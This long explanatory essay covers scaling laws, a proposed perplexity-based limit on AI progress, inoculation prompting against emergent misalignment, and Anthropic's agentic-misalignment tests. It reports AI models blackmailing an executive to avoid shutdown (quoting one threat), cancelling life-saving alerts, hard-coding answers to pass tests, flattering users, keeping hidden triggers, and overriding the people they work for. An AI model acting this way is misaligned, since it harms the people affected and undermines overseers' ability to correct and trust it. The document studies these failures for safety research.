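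The equations explain why "20 tokens per parameter" became a rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of tokens to parameters and shows that it hardly changes with the compute budget as long as α and β are nearly equal. The number itself is less stable, since Hoffmann's methods give 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget with one dataset and fitting method, and 73 billion with a different dataset and fitting method, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*.

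Many developers now ignore the rule on purpose. It minimises the loss for a given training budget, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but a company with hundreds of millions of users also pays for every answer. A smaller model trained for much longer costs more to train but less to use. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* adds the cost of answering to the equation and solves it again. Because the law is invertible, a builder whose goal changes can calculate a new design instead of starting a new round of trial and error.

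But that new goal leads developers to use very long training runs, which the old formula fits badly. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* found that models kept learning during these runs, but more slowly than the formula predicted, and that no single set of constants described both small and large models. Text is also running short, so developers repeat it, and the amount of distinct text a model is trained on is no longer the same as the total amount it processes. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds another variable to the formula to account for this difference.

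The method has also spread beyond language. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) applied it to a model that generates data about biological cells, with cells in place of tokens. The researchers fitted the formula to 22 runs, with errors of about 2 per cent or less, and held out four more to test its predictions. This is a stricter test than a close fit, because a formula with five adjustable constants can fit many points closely.

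A larger limitation is that D counts tokens regardless of their content. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and text from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. They judged the models on ten question-answering tests because loss isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different text. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, far fewer than leading models use, so the ratio may differ at full size. But if the ratio is even roughly right, much of the progress came from finding and filtering better text, and the scaling law doesn't cover how to do that.

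### Carrying the learning rate to a larger model

Builders also have to choose the learning rate. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high makes training unstable. The best value usually changes with the size of the network, so builders can't simply find it on a small model and reuse it on a larger one. Hoffmann and colleagues set it partly by rules of thumb.

Greg Yang and colleagues worked out a better way, called maximal update parametrisation, or μP. A unit in a neural network adds up signals from n units in the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight. Adam, a common version of the learning rule, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η in a single update. These movements all help reduce the same error, so their effects add up instead of mostly cancelling out, as random movements would, and the unit's output changes by roughly nη. At the same learning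 rate, doubling the network's width therefore roughly doubles this change.

To keep the change the same, the builder has to reduce the learning rate in proportion to the width:

η(large) = η(small) × n(small)/n(large)

Suppose a builder finds that a learning rate of 0.01 works best in a network 256 units wide and wants to train one 8,192 units wide. The large network is 32 times wider, so its learning rate should be 0.01/32, or about 0.0003. This formula applies to the weights between the inner layers. μP has other rules for the first and last layers and for the random starting weights.

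Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model, then rescaled its settings and used them to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The larger model did better than the published results for a model of that size, and the tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as the training.

The builder still has to find the best learning rate for the small model by trial. The derivation covers width and doesn't guarantee that the result will hold for other changes, such as a much longer run. Within those limits the law is invertible, and it is stronger than Hoffmann's formula in one respect, because theory explains why it should hold. Hoffmann's constants describe the results of a set of experiments, and nobody can deduce from them where the pattern will break.

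### What a lower loss leaves open

The loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so two models with the same loss can differ in which parts they predict well and which they predict badly. The loss also measures how well a model predicts text, while a builder usually cares about how the model behaves.

The scaling law used to plan Chinchilla predicted its lower loss, but not how truthful or toxic its output would be, or how it would score in individual subjects. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6 per cent, against Gopher's 29.5. Hoffmann and colleagues also had a program rate 25,000 pieces of text from Chinchilla for toxicity, and the average was almost the same as Gopher's, at 0.087 against 0.081. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and a test of moral judgement.

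Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning further weaken the connection between loss and behaviour, since they can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing the loss it had at the end of pretraining. This became a practical problem in late 2026, when OpenAI suggested using the loss to decide how fast AI should advance.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI consists mostly of ways to harness one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. On this view, the predictor's quality is the best single measure of progress. Pachocki expresses that quality as perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss, and proposes that AI companies agree not to go below a certain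 loss until they have reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for a wider set of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they think the limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

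A limit of this kind is attractive because it is a number, doesn't depend on a company's own account of how safe its model is, and captures efficiency gains that a limit on computation would miss. It also responds to a real change in how fast pretraining loss is falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The measurements come from a set of its own code that OpenAI keeps out of training.

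But the same figures show that loss fails to capture large gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mainly through post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

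Kaplan, whose 2020 law had started this line of work, was by then Anthropic's chief science officer, and he replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), one of his comparisons was that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

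Kaplan also argued that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of misalignment may be greater. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track the loss alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Companies could also manipulate the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to words containing Z. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Perplexities are hard to compare even when companies are honest. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes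 "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes Anthropic's perplexity per token look lower.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think companies should slow down now and that an imperfect limit could improve with use. These are reasonable arguments for having some limit, but they don't help anyone choose the number. To choose it, a regulator would need to know the loss at which each dangerous ability appears. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

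### A law for one quantity

For someone who wants the lowest loss from a given budget, a scaling law belongs in the top category of guidance, the invertible laws. DeepMind calculated a range for Chinchilla's size from measurements of smaller models, rather than guessing a size and then using theory to criticise the guess. It built a model within that range and got roughly the result it expected. The law has needed repeated revision, but that doesn't disqualify it, since the formulas for metal fatigue did too.

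Miller could reply that somebody had to invent the transformer, the type of network in all these experiments, before anyone could calculate how large to make one. This is true, and the pendulum also came before its formula. Scaling laws help builders choose sizes and amounts within a design they already have. They didn't supply the transformer, reinforcement learning from human ratings, or a better way of filtering text.

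The same law gives at most a hint to someone who wants to build an honest model, or one that can't help with a cyberattack. A much lower loss is a reason to expect new abilities and to test for them before release. To calculate a design for honesty, a builder would need a measure of honesty as easy to record as the loss, and a formula connecting that measure to something the builder can set. Researchers who want to change how a model behaves have mostly had to start from a particular failure and look for a training method that prevents it.

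## Inoculation prompting: a training method suggested by a failure

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then wrote insecure code, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). In this effect, called emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

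This finding means that a builder who fine-tunes a model on insecure code won't get one whose only fault is insecure code. But builders can't always keep bad examples out of training, because a flawed test can reward cheating and a human rater can reward flattery. Betley's team got a more useful result when it trained models on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The team found no emergent misalignment in these models, even though the assistant in the examples still wrote insecure code.

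### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In October 2025, two groups published a remedy called inoculation prompting. The builder adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leaves the training answers unchanged, and fine-tunes as usual. The finished model is then used without that request.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, attribute the effect to the prompt making the training answers more probable. Suppose all the answers are in Spanish. If the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01, its loss on that word is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, and training will change the weights substantially to make Spanish likelier. If the prompt contains "You always speak in Spanish", the probability might be 0.9 and the loss only about 0.1. This leaves little error to correct, so training does much less to make the model speak Spanish in general.

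Researchers tested inoculation prompting on GPT-4.1 with school maths problems whose answers they had translated into Spanish and put in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model answered unrelated questions in English, often in capitals, although the training data contained no capitalised English. In a repeat with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 35 per cent of answers were in capitalised English under one test prompt and 75 per cent under another. Without the instruction in training, the figure was 2 per cent or less.

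The researchers used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to counter emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced misaligned answers from models fine-tuned on insecure code or on cheating at tests. Fine-tuning models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused emergent misalignment, and the instruction reduced that too. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it, so inoculation had limited the spread of bad behaviour without removing the original habit. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar effect in three models with 6.9 billion weights each. A strong inoculation prompt cut the share of misaligned answers from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent.

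Tan and colleagues tested whether any added text would help by making the training prompts look different from the ones users write later. They tried a placebo that closely resembled a working prompt but didn't mention faulty code, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment. In another test, they first trained Qwen to answer in German after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation against German, but it didn't work without the earlier training. This suggests that a prompt works by calling up a trait the model already associates with it.

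One result fits this explanation less well. Models trained on lists of numbers can pick up a preference for owls if the model that generated the lists had been told to love owls. In Tan's experiment, GPT-4.1 named the owl its favourite animal about 10 per cent of the time before this training and 25 per cent afterwards. A prompt about hating owls prevented the increase, but a prompt about loving birds did not.

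### Learning something useful from flawed data

A method that prevented all learning would also prevent bad habits. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) therefore measured whether models trained on four kinds of flawed data still learned the useful part.

| Model | Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Result with inoculation |
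|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Python problems with solutions that hard-code the answer to the visible test | Passing the test without solving the problem | With two of four prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than before training |
| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance always go with high ratings | Relying on ambiance to predict the rating | The best prompt restored most of the lost accuracy |
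| Gemma 2B | 1,000 maths questions in which the user's proposed answer is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Most prompts asserting that the user was right reduced false agreement, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| Qwen 2 7B | 24,000 Reddit replies that are both persuasive and abusive | Abuse | Four of five prompts reduced abuse, with slightly more persuasive replies |

The researchers compared inoculation with training as usual and adding a safety instruction only when the model is in use. Inoculation generally did better. Instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour, such as "Do not write any code in C#", did much worse than instructions that asked for it.

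But small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. After training with prompts that instructed it to praise the user, Gemma praised users less but still agreed with their wrong answers.

### Predicting which prompt will work

If a prompt works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising, then prompts that elicit more of that behaviour should inoculate better. A developer could try many prompts on the original model, measure how strongly each one elicits the behaviour, and train with the strongest. This takes much less compute than fine-tuning a model with every prompt.

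Wichers and colleagues turn this idea into a simple equation. They assume that training with the prompt in place brings a trait to the level that the training data reward, and that a fixed share of this change remains once the prompt is gone:

T(after) = T(before) + k[T* − T(prompted)]

T(before) is the original model's score for the trait without the prompt, and T(prompted) is its score with the prompt. T* is the level that training rewards, and k is the share of the change that remains.

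Suppose a builder wants a model to give empathetic answers without being playful, but the training answers are both. The original model scores 10 out of 100 for playfulness, the training answers score 80, and k is 0.8. Training without an added prompt would raise the model's playfulness to 80. If the builder instead trains with a prompt that elicits a score of 60, the equation predicts a score of 10 + 0.8 × (80 − 60) = 26.

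| Prompt used in training | Playfulness it elicits beforehand | Predicted playfulness after training, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated instruction | 10 | 66 |
| A mild request for playfulness | 60 | 26 |
| A strong request | 80 | 10 |
| An extreme request | 90 | 2 |

The threshold is 80, the level of playfulness in the training data. If a prompt elicits at least this much, training doesn't make the model more playful than it was before. Above the threshold, training reduces the trait, because the prompted model is more playful than the data.

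The same equation applies to empathy. Suppose empathy starts at 40 and the data reward a level of 90. If the prompt leaves empathy at 40, training has a gap of 50 to close, and the predicted result is 40 + 0.8 × 50 = 80. But playful answers also tend to be warm, so the prompt might raise empathy to 70. The gap is then 20, and the predicted result is 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 56.

Something like this happened when the researchers tested the equation on GPT-4.1 mini. Asking for playfulness during training kept the model from becoming playful, but also kept it from learning empathy, which they wanted. The method worked very well when they wanted playfulness and inoculated against brevity, two traits that overlap less. Across 32 measurements, k was usually close to 1, and somewhat lower for large changes.

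The prediction was noisier in the main experiments. The correlation between what a prompt elicited and how well it inoculated was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and 0.69 for the Reddit replies, but only 0.57 for the maths questions and for a coding test on another model, Mixtral. A correlation of 0.57 means that elicitation accounts for about a third of the variation between prompts. In the maths experiment, every prompt that failed to elicit extra agreement also failed as an inoculation, but three that elicited a lot of it didn't work very well either, so the rule was better at rejecting bad prompts than at finding the best one. It can also reject prompts that work, since no prompt elicited any cheating from the original Qwen 2 model, yet some still worked as inoculations.

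### Known limits of the method

To use inoculation prompting, the builder has to know the unwanted behaviour before training, and a prompt must be able to elicit it. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that inoculation weakens during longer training on the coding and Reddit data, perhaps because the model learns to ignore the instruction. Inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to.

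Both groups tested only fine-tuning on written examples. Inoculation also seems to help in reinforcement learning, where Anthropic reported that it cut emergent misalignment from cheating on tasks by 75 to 90 per cent. Mallen, who co-wrote the Wichers paper, notes an apparent tension here, since general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning but fine-tuning needed quite specific ones.

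Suppressing a behaviour is also not always enough. A model that stops agreeing with a wrong answer still has to give the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely gave the right answer on a version of the maths test rebuilt so that they couldn't pass by a shortcut.

More seriously, the bad behaviour may still be there. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against three kinds of bad data, including insecure code and obvious lies. The models looked aligned on the usual test questions, but misbehaved when given the inoculation prompt or a harmless prompt of similar form, even one with the opposite meaning. Models trained on "educational" insecure code had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 showed significant emergent misalignment when the researchers added cues from the training prompts to the test questions, so the earlier result, which had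 looked like a clean success, was only a partial one.

Diluting the harmful training data with ordinary data has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When it was asked to write its answer inside a Python template, the rate was 25 per cent.

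Some of inoculation's apparent success may come from this kind of dependence on context. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about honey, sometimes suppressed traits too. The model had learned to show all its trained traits mainly when that prompt was present, so without it, wanted traits could disappear along with unwanted ones. Rewording the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways often brought back the wanted trait, but usually some of the unwanted one as well. Riché and Warncke still think most of the effect is genuine when the method works well.

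Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English instruction with an invented token that they removed before deployment, so that users couldn't type the instruction to bring the behaviour back. This worked for cheating on tasks but failed for flattery and harassment. They concluded that the token hides the behaviour behind inputs users can't reach rather than deleting it. That may be enough for an ordinary chatbot, but it is much less reassuring if the model must withstand every prompt an attacker might try.

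### Steering and adapters

A builder can also supply the unwanted trait without a prompt. Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues published a few months before the inoculation papers, adds it directly to the model's internal activity during training. To steer against malice, researchers record the model's average activity on malicious answers and on harmless ones. The difference is a vector v, a list of numbers that represents the trait. During fine-tuning they add it to the activity h at one layer of the network:

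h(steered) = h + εv

Here ε sets the strength. The researchers stop adding the vector when training ends.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with inoculation prompting on Qwen2.5-7B. After fine-tuning on malicious answers, the model scored 91.9 out of 100 for malice. Prompting reduced this to 31.5 and steering to 37.5. The same data also taught the model a harmless habit, writing in capitals, and the paper compares the two methods at strengths that reduced this habit by similar amounts. Both reductions were large. The model wrote 99.4 per cent in capitals without either method, 54.8 per cent with prompting and 50.8 per cent with steering.

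The methods differed more on a model that was already malicious. During further training on malicious answers, steering lowered the score by 61 points compared with no defence, while prompting lowered it by less than one. Prompting worked somewhat better in other tests that used a single fixed prompt instead of alternating among three, but steering still lowered the score much more.

This comparison also complicates the explanation based on surprise. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss on malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36, as that explanation predicts, but steering raised it to 3.97 and still protected the model. Grant and colleagues suggest that the vector supplies more malice than the training data contain, so training pushes the model back the other way, much as with the extreme request for playfulness. They consider neither method fully explained.

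Inoculation adapters extend this idea. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers attach to a model and train while the original weights stay fixed. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train one adapter to show only the unwanted trait. They freeze it, attach a second adapter and train that one on the flawed data. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, the second has less need to learn it. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

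The adapters don't need a prompt that elicits the trait. In one experiment, the training answers were in French and encoded in a cipher that the model couldn't produce on request. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed. With the adapters, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the data contained no unencoded French. The adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model for which prompting was ineffective because it refused to produce hate speech when prompted.

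The basic adapter left far fewer hidden triggers. The researchers tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, shared its keywords or copied its structure, and found no new triggers in the three experiments they checked. A random adapter gave almost no protection, which suggests that the trait an adapter carries matters. But the basic adapter also taught less of the wanted behaviour than prompting did, and variants that taught more of it left more triggers. The adapters did better on average over nine experiments, though with wide margins of error.

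### Whether the explanation came before the method

The research on emergent misalignment showed that a request for insecure code could stop bad behaviour from spreading, but inoculation prompting still required somebody to think of adding such requests to other flawed data and test whether this worked. *Inoculation prompting*, the joint announcement of the two papers, lists the educational-code result as a closely related idea. Tan and colleagues use inoculation to explain that result, but don't present it as the source of their method.

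The Wichers group began with a different explanation from the one it later favoured. In the discussion under the announcement, a member of the project recalled the "original theory" that an instruction to cheat would make cheating a form of obedience, so training wouldn't teach the model to disobey. The member later guessed that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona. One reason for this guess was that asking for cheating while training on honest solutions had caused no significant loss of performance. If the original theory were the full explanation, that training should have taught the model to ignore instructions. The method worked even though the theory that led to it was doubtful, much as in Bunge's example of telescope makers and geometrical optics.

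The earlier findings still deserve some credit. The two groups learned only late in their research that they were working on the same technique, and Chen's group had recently published a similar one. This suggests that the idea had become easier to find. But researchers had been labelling good and bad training text for years, so the technique might have appeared without the work on emergent misalignment.

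With adapters, the explanation came before the method. Riché and colleagues started from the idea that supplying a trait during training reduces the pressure to learn it, and looked for a stronger way to supply it. This gave them a good reason to try adapters, but Tan, who first proposed them, got no positive results from the early experiments, and the researchers still had to find a version that worked.

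On the four-part scale, the educational-code result was a hint and inoculation prompting is a tested rule. The threshold equation resembles an invertible law in that a builder can solve it for the score a prompt must elicit, but it doesn't supply a prompt with that score, and prompts with similar scores can work very differently. For a builder who wants the bad behaviour gone under every prompt, the evidence so far amounts to an exclusion: an ordinary inoculation prompt won't be enough. Inoculation also doesn't add good behaviour that is missing from the data. Training on better reasons for good conduct aims to do that.

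## Blackmail tests at Anthropic: from a failed evaluation to new training data

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models would harm people to reach a goal or stay in operation. Researchers placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in fictional companies, with access to internal email. In one scenario, the model read that the company would shut it down at 5 p.m. and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* quotes Claude's message to him, which threatened to send details of the affair to the board and others and ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

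Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, according to *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025). The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models would cancel an emergency alert needed to save the executive's life. Anthropic calls this behaviour agentic misalignment because the models were working as agents, taking actions with tools such as email instead of only answering questions.

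The percentages show that the models' safety training hadn't ruled out blackmail, but they aren't estimates of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic had built the scenarios to leave a model only two options, failure or harm, and it said that real workplaces usually offer others.

### Three explanations for the blackmail

The test didn't show which part of training was at fault. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) began with three possible explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded this behaviour by mistake. Training for other abilities might have generalised badly. The third possibility was that the safety training had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people.

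Anthropic now thinks a gap in its safety training data was largely responsible for the blackmail. When it trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of that data consisted of conversations with a user in which the model did not use tools as an agent. Such data had been enough for models that people mostly used as chatbots.

Several experiments support this explanation. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good conduct to a particular character. The researchers also trained a model that had only been pretrained on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs. Misconduct on the tests fell significantly, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account, adds that a scaled-down version of the usual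 safety training reduced misconduct in a smaller model only slightly, and the improvement soon levelled off. Misconduct should have risen if safety training had been rewarding blackmail.

This is weaker evidence against the idea that training for other abilities caused the problem, because the runs used mostly safety data and left out most of that other training. The success of the stories also doesn't prove that a gap caused the problem, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it.

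Tool-use training can cause this kind of misconduct, at least in another model. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 artificial examples of an agent using tools, then ran part of Anthropic's test suite. The original model leaked confidential information in 4.6 per cent of runs, compared with 15.5 per cent after training on examples that were harmless from the start. This shows that the second explanation is realistic, but not what happened to Claude, because blackmail didn't increase after this training and Dixit used fine-tuning as a stand-in for reinforcement learning.

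### Training on refusals

Anthropic first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude on good responses to scenarios like the ones in the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, called honeypots, in which an AI with a strong goal has an unethical way to achieve it. Researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which Claude resisted the temptation and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then measured the model's average rate of misconduct on tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

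The rate fell only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent, even though every training example showed an AI resisting a very similar temptation. Choosing examples with the reward model that Anthropic used at the time worked even worse.

The researchers then produced new responses by telling Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed this instruction before training. In the new responses, Claude made the same choice as before but focused more on the ethics of it. In one original example, an AI that assesses damaged boats declines to sabotage a rival system after writing mostly about vessel safety and the rival's poor record. In one new example, an AI facing an unfair comparison explains that altering the data would be falsification, and plans to object openly through the proper channels.

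Training on the new responses reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent. Increasing the data from roughly 30 million tokens to 85 million reduced it to about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that good reasoning matters more than the good action alone. By "reasoning" they mean the explanation the model writes in its answer, since they had switched off its separate private reasoning.

Another variant used the same principle as inoculation prompting. The researchers put an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses and kept it there during training. Kutasov and colleagues report that this reduced misconduct further because the instruction made the model more inclined to misbehave, so there was more misbehavior for training to correct.

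### Advice to people with dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, a user faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice, and the AI itself is never tempted. Usually, breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would help the user achieve a reasonable goal. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Attacks now move faster than staff can approve a response, but an earlier automatic response cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to choose a number, asks what went wrong in the earlier incident, and suggests letting the system take small, reversible measures immediately while people approve the drastic ones.

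Training on 3 million tokens of such advice matched the result of training on the 85 million tokens of honeypots. The advice also produced better behaviour on an automated assessment that covers many other kinds of misconduct.

Claude wrote this dataset in stages. The researchers divided Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave, into sections. Claude used these sections to invent situations and draft users' questions, then revised the questions to sound more natural. Next, it was instructed to follow the constitution and drafted answers. Finally, it reread each conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

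Skipping the revision of the questions raised misconduct to 2 per cent, an increase within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewriting of the answers raised it to 19 per cent, nearly as high as before this training. Conversations about dilemmas were therefore not enough, and most of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

The comparison doesn't show why the rewritten answers helped. Rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice or the tone, and the researchers didn't vary these separately. The dataset was also closer to the tests than its format suggests. To generate it, the researchers first told Claude which behaviour they were worried about (extreme action to advance its own interests) and asked for relevant principles.

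The training changed how the model reasoned in the blackmail test. Before it, a model might call blackmail an "ethical gray area" and go ahead because its goal was important. In one example from after the training, the model considered five options and accepted the shutdown. It wrote that an AI that would blackmail its operators to survive is "exactly the kind of AI that should be shut down".

### How training on the test weakened it

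Training on honeypots lowered the blackmail score but didn't improve results on the wider automated assessment. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the only released models whose training included honeypot data. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on honeypots.

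A test with three scenarios is useful only if behaviour in them indicates behaviour in others. Suppose that half of a developer's candidate models are sound, meaning that they behave well in all sorts of dilemmas, and that 95 per cent of sound models and 20 per cent of unsound ones pass the test. The probability that a model which passes is sound is then

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83

Now suppose that the developer trains all of them on similar scenarios, and that 90 per cent of the unsound models learn to pass while remaining unsound elsewhere. The probability becomes

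0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The developer would have learned almost nothing from a pass, since half of the models were sound to begin with. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a risk. Kutasov and colleagues are wary of this training because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They would still train directly on a narrow fault, such as vulnerability to a particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards, because in that case the tested behaviour is the whole problem.

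Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5, this is weak evidence of good character. The test's publicity is a problem for later models, because their pretraining data may describe it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no blackmail in a small-scale rerun of the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

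Some of the original researchers have since written new tests. In the simulations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues), recent models from several companies, including Anthropic, blocked or altered work without authorisation when they objected to it, though the Claude models told the team what they had done. The researchers deliberately searched for failures, so their results don't show how common such behaviour is. But a model that never blackmails anyone in the old test may still override the people it works for.

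### Training on the constitution and on stories

Because the advice data had worked, Kutasov and colleagues tried teaching Claude the whole constitution. They had Claude write documents that discussed the constitution or described an AI following it, in the style of ordinary pretraining text such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. For variety, Claude first listed about a hundred types of document and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It then wrote the documents, revised them, and scored them so that the researchers could discard those that didn't fit the constitution.

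Training on documents taught the model the constitution's contents better than training on question-and-answer conversations with the same information. The researchers suspect that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents and learns from conversations how to use it. A model trained on conversations full of unfamiliar facts about Claude might learn that the assistant makes things up.

A model could also learn to recite the constitution without following it. In these experiments, models that knew it better tended to blackmail less, but they answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did this.

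The researchers then added about 12,000 stories. Many were about difficult but ordinary conversations, and their narration described how the AI character handled criticism, set boundaries and stayed calm. Adding them reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone. The best mixture of constitution documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent, though neither the documents nor the stories dealt with the test scenario. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

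A rate of 19 per cent is still far too high for a released model, but the documents were only one stage of training. Models first trained on better documents or conversations kept their advantage during reinforcement learning on safety tasks. More varied safety tasks also helped. Anthropic took conversations in which users make harmful requests, then added descriptions of tools and more complicated background instructions. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but misconduct on the honeypot tests fell somewhat faster. Variety may not always help, since one theory predicts that more varied training favours models that seek reward.

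### The procedure Anthropic now follows

Anthropic has turned this work into a standard procedure with four steps. Popper and Miller's distinction between criticism and invention cuts across them.

| Step | Criticism | Invention |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a problem and propose its cause | A test reveals the misconduct | Researchers think of possible causes |
| Test the proposed causes | Experiments count against some of them | Researchers devise experiments that could tell the causes apart |
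| Develop solutions that also work on a held-out test | The test rejects solutions that don't generalise | Researchers and models devise new training data |
| Apply the solution to a large training run and monitor it | Monitoring can reveal side effects or a failure to improve | Little, unless something goes wrong |

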